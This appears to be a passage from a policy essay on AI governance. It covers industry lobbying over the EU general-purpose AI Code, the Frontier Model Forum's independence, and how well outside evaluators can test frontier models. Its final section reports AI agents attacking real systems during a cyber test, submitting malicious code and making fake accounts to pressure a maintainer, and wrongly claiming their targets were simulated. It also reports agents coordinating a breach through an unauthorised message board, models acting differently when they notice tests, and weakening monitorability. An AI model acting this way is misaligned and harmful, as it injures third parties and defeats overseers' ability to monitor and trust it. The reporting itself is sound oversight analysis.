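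Besides accepting comments, the chairs held separate workshops for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) promised more workshops in the last round. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that a few leading American companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, who works at The Future Society, are well placed to know, but they wrote as critics of the companies and don't say who saw the text or what changed as a result.

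### What the lobbying investigation found

The fullest account of the companies' advantages is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl from April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they were looking for it. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and read lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Their main findings about access were:

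- Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the guest list for the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops.
- The other participants were supposed to receive the workshops' minutes, but sources said they did not.
- In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute themselves or type comments, but they could send emojis.
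- Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for providers. The denial also does not answer what Nemitz and Oueslati wrote about late access to the text, because it came about two months earlier.

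Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but an hour with the drafters gives more influence than a vote on which question the drafters should answer. The workshops also had a legitimate purpose, since the drafters needed to know what was feasible for developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Sharing the minutes would have kept most of the benefit and let outsiders challenge what the companies said.

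Other participants objected to the pace. The European Writers' Council complained privately to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure". Its secretary general never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down names from the screen during meetings. Sometimes the deadline to request a speaking slot passed before anyone had seen the document under discussion. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others out. These conditions favor participants with the most staff, even if nobody intends that.

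### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office also gave a support contract to two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot since 2023, and won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank.

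Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in May 2025, arguing that the two consultancies' commercial interests should have ruled them out (Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the contractors. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A contractor could leave an inconvenient point out of a summary, but would have much less influence than someone drafting the text.

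The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Ombudsman later described three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, but The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* does not list the consultants among their subjects. She may have closed the case by then or never opened an inquiry, so the complaint remains an allegation.

### The companies' case against the drafts

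The companies mainly objected that the drafters were adding duties that Europe's legislators had not approved. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft told member states that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of rules that were too prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous.

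The objection has some legal basis. The Code is meant to show how a developer can meet the Act's duties, and the Act does not plainly require outside testing, since its recital on the subject mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. A developer could fairly ask why a guide to compliance should demand more than the law does. A company that refused to sign would have to show the AI Office that its own methods were good enough, which could take a lot of work.

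Pressure also came from outside the companies. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission criticising the Code. Since the Act passed, the Commission itself had turned towards cutting red tape and raising competitiveness, a shift that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) described as a challenge for the Code. Lobbying by developers is therefore only one possible reason for any requirement that became weaker in 2025.

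### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The campaigners published their investigation before the final text existed, so their conclusion that companies had weakened the Code rests on the first three drafts. The table compares the third draft with the final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

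| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Outsiders assess every systemic risk the company has identified, starting in November 2025 | Outsiders run model evaluations, with no delayed start |
| Risks every company must assess | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control | The same four |
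| Other risks | Those the company can reasonably foresee and that are specific to the most advanced capabilities | The company must list and analyse possible risks in five areas, including fundamental rights, and then identify which are systemic |
| Safeguards such as filters | "Proportionate and state-of-the-art" | "Appropriate" |
| Routine checks | The company updates its report on a model after material changes | It also updates reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and regularly reviews whether it has followed its own framework |

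Outside testing was one of the most disputed requirements, and in March the think tank interface (2025) called it "fiercely contested". Stakeholders had told the drafters that there were too few mature evaluators, and some worried about trade secrets. The third draft therefore gave companies until November 2025 to comply and let them turn away evaluators who would not protect confidential information. The final chapter drops the delay but still lets companies turn away those evaluators.

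The requirement for outside testing survived in the final Code, but companies and their allies won some exceptions. Both the third draft and the final text exempt a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe. They also exempt a company that looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. The final text suggests a longer search, with a public call open for 20 business days instead of two weeks. But it requires outsiders only to test the model, whereas the third draft had them assess its risks more broadly.

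The evidence of influence is strongest for the list of risks that every company had to assess. The second draft of the code included large-scale, illegal discrimination on that list. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make it optional, and the third draft did so. The final chapter did not put it back on the compulsory list.

The drafters said instead that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is how the Act defines systemic risk, and that other laws dealt better with some of the rest. Their argument is reasonable, since much weaker models can also discriminate, but the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, and a recital to the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. The drafters could have decided either way without misreading the law, so it is harder to dismiss the lobbying as irrelevant.

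The final text partly reversed this change. A company must now consider discrimination when it lists possible risks, but it still decides whether the risk is systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

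Providers in particular had complained about paperwork in the second draft and preferred to reassess their frameworks after material changes rather than at fixed intervals. The third draft largely gave them what they wanted by removing a review of whether each company had followed its own framework. The final chapter restored such a review, at least once every 12 months, and requires the company to record any breaches and the reasons for them. The companies therefore did not simply weaken each draft a little more. Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* also found firmer commitments in the final copyright chapter than in the third draft.

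Changes in wording can also make a concession look larger than it is. The third draft required companies to protect unreleased model weights to at least level 3 on a scale from RAND. The final text drops that minimum and has each company set its own security goal. But the goal, as the glossary defines it, must cover attacks by the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that level 3 should stop. The main loss is the third draft's explicit mention of levels 4 and 5, which deal with stronger attackers such as states.

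### Who decides what counts as the state of the art

The change from "state-of-the-art" safeguards to "appropriate" ones could matter more than any of these, depending on how the glossary defines the state of the art. In the third draft, a method was state of the art if industry consensus reasonably placed it at the forefront, or if the AI Office confirmed this in guidance. In the final version of the chapter, acceptance among providers defines only best practice, and the state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

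In the earlier example, three developers use a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests, although a 99% filter is on the market. The third draft required them to use state-of-the-art safeguards, but they could have argued that industry consensus did not yet place the 99% filter at the forefront. The AI Office could have overruled them by issuing guidance. Under the final text, the 99% filter can be state of the art whatever the three developers think of it. However, they only need an "appropriate" filter, and the glossary says that a company may achieve this through best practice, which here is the 90% filter.

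The developers could still lose that argument. An appropriate measure must be suitable and necessary for reducing the risk, and a recital says that this will "often" require at least the state of the art. The AI Office could reasonably conclude that a filter which lets through 10,000 dangerous requests a year is unsuitable when a much better one is available. But each company could cite the others' practices in its defense. The duty is stricter for model testing, where the final text still requires evaluations that are at least state of the art.

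The drafters did not publicly explain this change as they had explained earlier ones. Each section of the third draft ended with a summary of what had changed and often why, but the final chapter has no such summaries. The change might have been a concession to companies. It might also have been made for legal reasons, since the drafters had to keep the duties proportionate and the Act does not require the best available safeguard in every case.

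The Code also lets each company define its own levels of risk and its own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The levels must be measurable, and the company has to justify them and add a safety margin. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted framework, along with a detailed report on each model by the time that model goes on sale. These documents are close to a safety case, except that the company does not have to wait for approval.

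The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the third draft's direction "largely draws on companies existing safety and security practices" and on their voluntary international commitments. That still fairly describes the final chapter's structure. But the Code has also influenced companies. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that the Code makes compulsory, including harmful manipulation, which most company frameworks had left out.

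### Signatories, approval and enforcement

By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. It announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

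The Commission says that signatories who follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance with the Act in another way. Under the Code, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. If its members agree on which safeguards are appropriate, they will have another chance to shape the standard by which the Office judges them.

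The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both had to find the Code adequate. The Commission approved it a day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to excuse some companies from recording their energy use, which the Act requires. The Commission later replied that its role was limited to judging the Code as a whole. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify why it could not assess individual parts (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026)).

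If the Commission is right that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole, its approval was a weaker check than it sounds. An official who thought the word "appropriate" was too weak could have objected only by rejecting all three chapters, just as companies needed guidance on their new duties. The Commission could then have written its own rules, but that would have taken time.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for newer models since August 2026, and from August 2027 it will also be able to enforce them for models that were on the market before the duties began. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will read the Code.

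Staffing at the AI Office may matter as much as the Code's wording, because without people who follow developments at the frontier of AI, the Office might not learn that the 99% filter exists. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine experts who wrote the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following those developments, and urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people.

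### Whether this was capture

Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard for proving regulatory capture is easier to apply to the Code than to most AI policy. The Act sets out a view of the public interest that elected legislators approved, and the published drafts show many of the shifts in the Code.

Discrimination comes closest to meeting the standard for proven capture. The drafters moved it off the compulsory list after two of the largest companies asked them to, and the companies' matching lobbying papers leave little doubt about what they intended. But the drafters also had a legal reason that could have led them to the same decision without lobbying, so I would call this probable influence rather than proven capture.

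The evidence that companies shaped the rest of the safety chapter is weaker. The code kept outside testing in a somewhat narrower form, and the terms on routine checks became less favorable to companies between March and July. The softer duty on safeguards is a real change, but there is no public evidence that a company asked for it. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence either way, because Meta announced its decision before it could have read the final text.

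Companies could also have influenced the Code without lobbying for changes. A voluntary code looks like a failure if the leading developers don't sign it, and Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to treat the companies' signatures as the measure of success. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Drafters who feared that companies would refuse to sign might have softened a requirement before any company objected to it, and lobbying papers would contain no evidence of that.

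The AI Office could settle part of the question by publishing the minutes of the provider workshops, the version of the text that the leading companies saw early, and their comments on it. Anyone could then check whether that version already contained the word "appropriate".

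## Whether the Frontier Model Forum is independent enough to set norms

The third draft of the EU Code let industry consensus help decide what counted as the state of the art, and California's SB 53 requires each developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The obvious candidate to establish what the industry agrees on is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers whose first task is to identify best practices. The Forum has no legal power, but a court or regulator that relied on its reports would be judging companies by what their own association wrote.

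### Six companies and their appointees

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its US tax status is 501(c)(6), the category for business associations. It aims to identify best practices, support the development of standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

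To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out universities and outside evaluators such as METR. According to the forum's *Membership* page, the company must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, show that its safety reviews could delay a release, support outside evaluations, and help fund the forum for at least three years. The forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for a year or more, so a company slightly behind the leaders could qualify.

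These criteria require a company to have safety processes but set no minimum standard for them. All three developers with 90% filters in the earlier example could join.

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to the forum's first tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company. Several work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People whose job is to represent developers to governments therefore help oversee the body that defines good practice for developers.

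The tax return lists four of the five voting directors at the time as independent. These appear to be the four company appointees, and the exception appears to be Chris Meserole, the executive director, because the forum pays him. On this form, "independent" mainly means that a director has no financial ties to the forum itself, so a director can qualify even if their employer has an interest in what the forum publishes.

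The forum collected $2 million in members' fees in its first year, when it had four founders, and its revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025, when it had six members. Both figures fit an equal fee of about $500,000 per company. If my inference is right, one departure would cut the forum's income by a sixth. METR, which tests models for several of the same companies, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

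Meserole joined the forum in October 2023, and the second employee arrived in March 2024. In that first year the forum had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy. That is unsurprising with two staff, but it meant that an employee who thought a report was too soft on the members would have had no formal way to say so.

### Advice without lobbying

On the day the forum launched, Confino (2023) suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The forum says it does not lobby, and its first tax return is consistent with this, reporting no lobbying costs above a $2,000 threshold.

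The forum does advise the government, however. Its *Publications* page lists five submissions to US government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026. In June 2026, Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, then advised Congress to strengthen existing voluntary channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law and on when the public could see information that companies had volunteered.

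This may be good advice, because a new reporting system could take years to earn companies' trust. The advice would also suit any developer that prefers voluntary reporting to a legal duty. A director who answers to six developers is poorly placed to tell Congress that the voluntary channels have failed, even if he comes to believe it.

### The advisory board that disappeared

The founders originally planned to give outsiders a regular role. They promised in their joint 2023 announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide the forum's strategy and priorities, with members from a range of backgrounds and perspectives.

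In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still said that a global advisory board, including people from academia and civil society, would inform the forum's work. Two years later the page no longer mentioned the board. The annual report published in between names the company directors but no advisers. The promise seems to have lapsed without a public explanation.

An advisory board would have been a weak check, because the companies could have ignored it. But its members would have seen the forum's priorities early, and a well-known scientist who resigned in protest would have alerted the public to a problem. No outsider currently holds a role that would allow this.

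Outsiders contribute to some of the forum's work. It holds regular meetings on biological risks with experts from inside and outside its member companies, and these informed three of its briefs. One of them, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), draws on discussions among members and the wider biosafety community about when a model's biological abilities should trigger further tests or stronger safeguards. The forum describes the result as an emerging industry consensus. A biologist who thought a threshold was too high would have to publish the objection elsewhere or rely on the forum to record it.

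### What the forum produces

By the end of July 2026 the forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The technical reports explain how to put a safety framework into practice, including how to set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors.

The technical reports mostly describe what companies do. The forum calls its report on capability tests a "snapshot of current practices". *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards that members already use or are researching, along with their known limitations. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) starts from the observation that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

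In the earlier example, such a report could accurately state that leading developers use filters, that the filters miss about 10% of dangerous requests, and that researchers are working on better ones. Readers would learn a lot about filters but not whether blocking 90% is good enough. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse" and input from many kinds of people. This is a sensible limit on what six companies should decide, but a court that cites the report as good practice may overlook it.

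The forum also gives members a private way to warn one another. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to steal a model), and dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI discovered a prompt that made its model write working attack code, it could alert five other companies before anyone tried the prompt on their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrow because it covers only risks to national security and public safety.

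The forum's information-sharing agreement would be the hardest part of its work for an outsider to replace, and it is also the hardest to assess from outside. Amazon and Anthropic were both parties to the agreement when a jailbreak that Amazon had found apparently led the government to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. It is unclear whether Amazon had first reported the jailbreak through the forum.

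### The AI Safety Fund

The forum's third line of work is research funding. The four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with about $12 million. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second in November 2025.

One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions are about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory, and many include original photographs or microscope images. Companies, regulators and academics can all use the test, so the grant has given outsiders a way to check what a developer says about its own model.

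An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. The forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research. Companies that helped pay for the fund now also appoint the directors of the body that awards its grants. No evidence suggests that this has changed who gets a grant, but a researcher who wanted to study weaknesses in members' safety frameworks might reasonably hesitate to apply.

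### From a company's draft to a common scale

The forum's newest document goes further than describing current practice. In November 2026 it released a system for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

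- how much capability the attacker gains
- how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

On a shared scale, a prompt that reveals facts already in security textbooks would presumably rate low, even if anyone could use it, while a short prompt that lets a beginner break into hospital networks should rate very high. Such a scale could help companies fix the worst problems first and help a government explain why it acted on one jailbreak and ignored another.

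Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale for the same purpose. The forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, does not explain how much the framework draws on that draft. In the announcement, an Anthropic executive thanks the forum's staff and "the security experts across member companies who put this together". Representatives of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also praise the framework, though nobody from Meta does.

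The forum is accepting public comments until 21 December and will review them "in consultation with our members". It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This is an important check, but assessors could agree perfectly on their ratings and the scale could still be too lenient. If a regulator later required companies to fix every top-tier jailbreak within a week, the companies themselves would have set the threshold that determines how much work they had to do.

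Formal standards are a second possible route to official recognition for the forum's reports. INCITS, an American committee that develops information technology standards, has a draft called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". Meserole cited it in his testimony as part of the effort to standardize safety frameworks, and said that the forum contributes to standards work. He did not say that the forum had helped to write this draft or that the draft relies on its reports. The forum has also commented on NIST's guidance about the misuse of powerful models and on its outline for a testing standard. The forum can therefore put its views to standard-setters, but none of these contacts shows that an official text has adopted a forum report as good practice, which would be evidence of recognition.

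### How the forum compares with FINRA

FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers, is a useful comparison because its members also pay for it.

| Test of independence | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | One appointee from each member company | A majority from outside the industry |
| Who pays | Members | Members, through compulsory fees |
| Who reviews its drafts | Members; outside experts on some subjects; the public for the jailbreak scale | The SEC, after public comment |
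| Where disagreement appears | No dissents or minority reports on its publications page | In public comments to the SEC |
| Whether it can expel a member | Its membership page gives no procedure | Yes, subject to SEC review |
| Whether it can require more than members already do | No, though it can recommend more | Yes, usually with SEC approval |

Industry money is the only thing they have in common, so it can't explain most of the difference between them. Giving outsiders a majority on the forum's board would help more than replacing its fees with a government grant.

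The forum has no way to expel members, but this is less damaging than it looks. OpenAI was still a member and endorsing the forum's work in November 2026, three months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach. Expelling it would have cut off the other members from warnings by a company whose safeguards had just failed. A public finding that a member had fallen short would be more useful than expulsion, but the forum has no published procedure for that either.

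### Good technical work from a dependent body

A body can depend on its members and still be right about the technical details. The mitigations report sets out the weaknesses of members' safeguards, and Meserole told Congress that many public tests of cyber ability had become too easy to be informative. He also warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were already using frontier models. If the Forum existed only to improve its members' image, it would have had little reason to volunteer any of this.

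The case for the forum is that it pools knowledge that no single company or outsider has, and claims no power to regulate. Engineers at six competing companies can compare safeguards that none of them would describe fully in public. A smaller developer can read the reports and avoid repeating the leaders' mistakes. When researchers scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, the six members took the top six places. But the forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, so the scores aren't good evidence that membership improves behavior.

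Critics can still object to the forum as a source of norms because it has no published sanctions, gives outsiders little say, and limits membership to the kind of company whose conduct it describes. Its lack of power is also a weaker defence than it seems. The forum cannot make anyone follow a report, but a company's lawyer could present one as the industry consensus mentioned in SB 53.

I would treat the forum's reports as good evidence of what leading developers do and which safeguards are feasible, but as very weak evidence of what developers ought to do. An HSE-style regulator could treat the reports like a trade federation's guidance and check them before recognising any part. In the example of the three developers, it could use the forum's figures for how well each filter performs, but decide for itself to require the 99% filter.

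### The forum's role beside a Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a separate Standards Authority, which suggests that they too see the forum as unsuited to setting and applying standards. One reason may be that Meta, which opposed an industry regulator, has the same right as each founder to appoint a director to the forum's board. Microsoft, the fourth founder, and Amazon would also have a say in the forum's decisions.

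The forum and the Authority would work on many of the same issues. The forum has already published a report on third-party assessments and a brief on incident reporting, both subjects on the Authority's agenda, so the Authority could adopt large parts of these documents. A description of what six companies did in 2025 might then become a requirement in 2027, even though no one outside the industry had judged whether it was enough. Stan notes that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI shortly before the plan became public.

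The forum would probably be most useful as a technical reference for the Authority and a private channel for urgent warnings, with no part in deciding what passes. For that division of roles to work, outsiders need to see where the forum's reports reflect its members' preferences. When the consultation on the jailbreak scale closes on 21 December, the forum could start by publishing every comment it received, with its reasons for rejecting any that asked for a stricter scale.

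## Whether outside evaluators are able and independent enough to judge

If the Frontier Model Forum publishes the comments on its jailbreak scale, people outside the industry will need to work out which comments are right. Many in Washington doubt that they can. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September 2026 that companies have the most expertise in AI. It also reports that some officials and executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. The record since 2025 gives more reason to trust outside evaluators' ability than their independence.

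Ability covers three separate judgements: what a model can do, whether a safeguard works, and how much protection is enough.

### Testing what a model can do

To measure a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs the model with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to answer may still be capable of answering. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before acting, also helps. Developers usually control access to both.

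METR's record shows how much outside evaluation depends on developers' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Two covered only DeepSeek models, and one covered both DeepSeek and Qwen models.

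The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many models before release, and in July 2026 one of its tests went badly wrong. AISI had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

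AISI then investigated why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the challenge in simulation and asked the model about its scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An evaluator who accepted the model's written reasoning could have dismissed the attacks as honest confusion, so this finding from outside the developer is important for interpreting such tests.

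Anthropic ran its own analysis in parallel with the outside evaluation, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two analyses disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Anthropic has an advantage here because it knows how it trained the models. But the question is hard for insiders too, because good behavior from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

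### Testing whether a safeguard works

A skilled outsider can measure a simple filter with little help. If she sends 1,000 dangerous test requests, a filter that blocks 90% of them will let through about 100, and one that blocks 99% will let through about 10, a difference far too large to be luck. She needs the developer to leave her account open during the test, and she needs the company's logs to learn how many legitimate users the filter blocks.

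AISI has done this kind of work for years. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had increased roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. An outside evaluator that tests several companies' models can also see that protection varies between them, which a developer testing only its own model cannot.

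Safeguards inside a company are harder for outside evaluators to access. Developers use monitoring systems, often including a second AI model, to catch their own agents misbehaving. METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from within. According to METR (2026), it found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have now been fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report.

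The latest AISI results are less reassuring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Pre-release tests indicate that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

Outsiders have also examined safeguards that had already failed. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the hack over several days. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report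 mostly confirmed what people already knew and included little about the company's decisions or safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing.

Reed (2026) reports in *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* that the investigators had only six days and just over 1,000 transcripts to examine an episode involving tens of thousands of agents. If a crucial behavior appeared in one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of that size would miss it more than a third of the time.

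Preparing for an outside check can reveal what a developer's own search missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have searched again if it had not been preparing transcripts for METR, though METR could not have searched on that scale without the company's help.

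### Saying how much protection is enough

Outsiders have challenged developers' conclusions as well as their measurements. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

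A second review in November was more favorable, though it identified another possible understatement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An outsider with enough access can therefore dispute how a developer applies its own standard, though this doesn't show whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place.

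In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it judged the model's deception unacceptable. Anthropic, which alone could decide how to respond, published the advice, said it had fixed an underlying flaw, and released a later version.

AISI is also cautious about this role. In October it set out the practices it considers most urgent for developers, to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Inside information can improve an estimate of the risk that remains after a safeguard, but neither AISI nor METR has the authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

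### Access on the developers' terms

METR has disclosed the conditions of its work in unusual detail. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the argument depended, but could not publish the answers. The broadest exercise so far was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October and was much lighter. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

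| Work | What METR could examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, 2025 | An unredacted internal review, sample test data, and evidence behind an earlier ruling on a model's abilities | METR could not publish the checklist answers |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | The strongest internal models of four developers, their raw reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored AI | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
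| Test of Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | Monitoring systems, from inside the company | Anthropic got the full 26 pages; some METR staff got a redacted version |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

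The most damaging of these conditions was that any of the four companies could withdraw without the public learning it had taken part, even if METR had found something alarming there. METR concedes that it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships. For the same reason, it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a regulator would need such comparisons to choose between a 90% filter and a 99% one.

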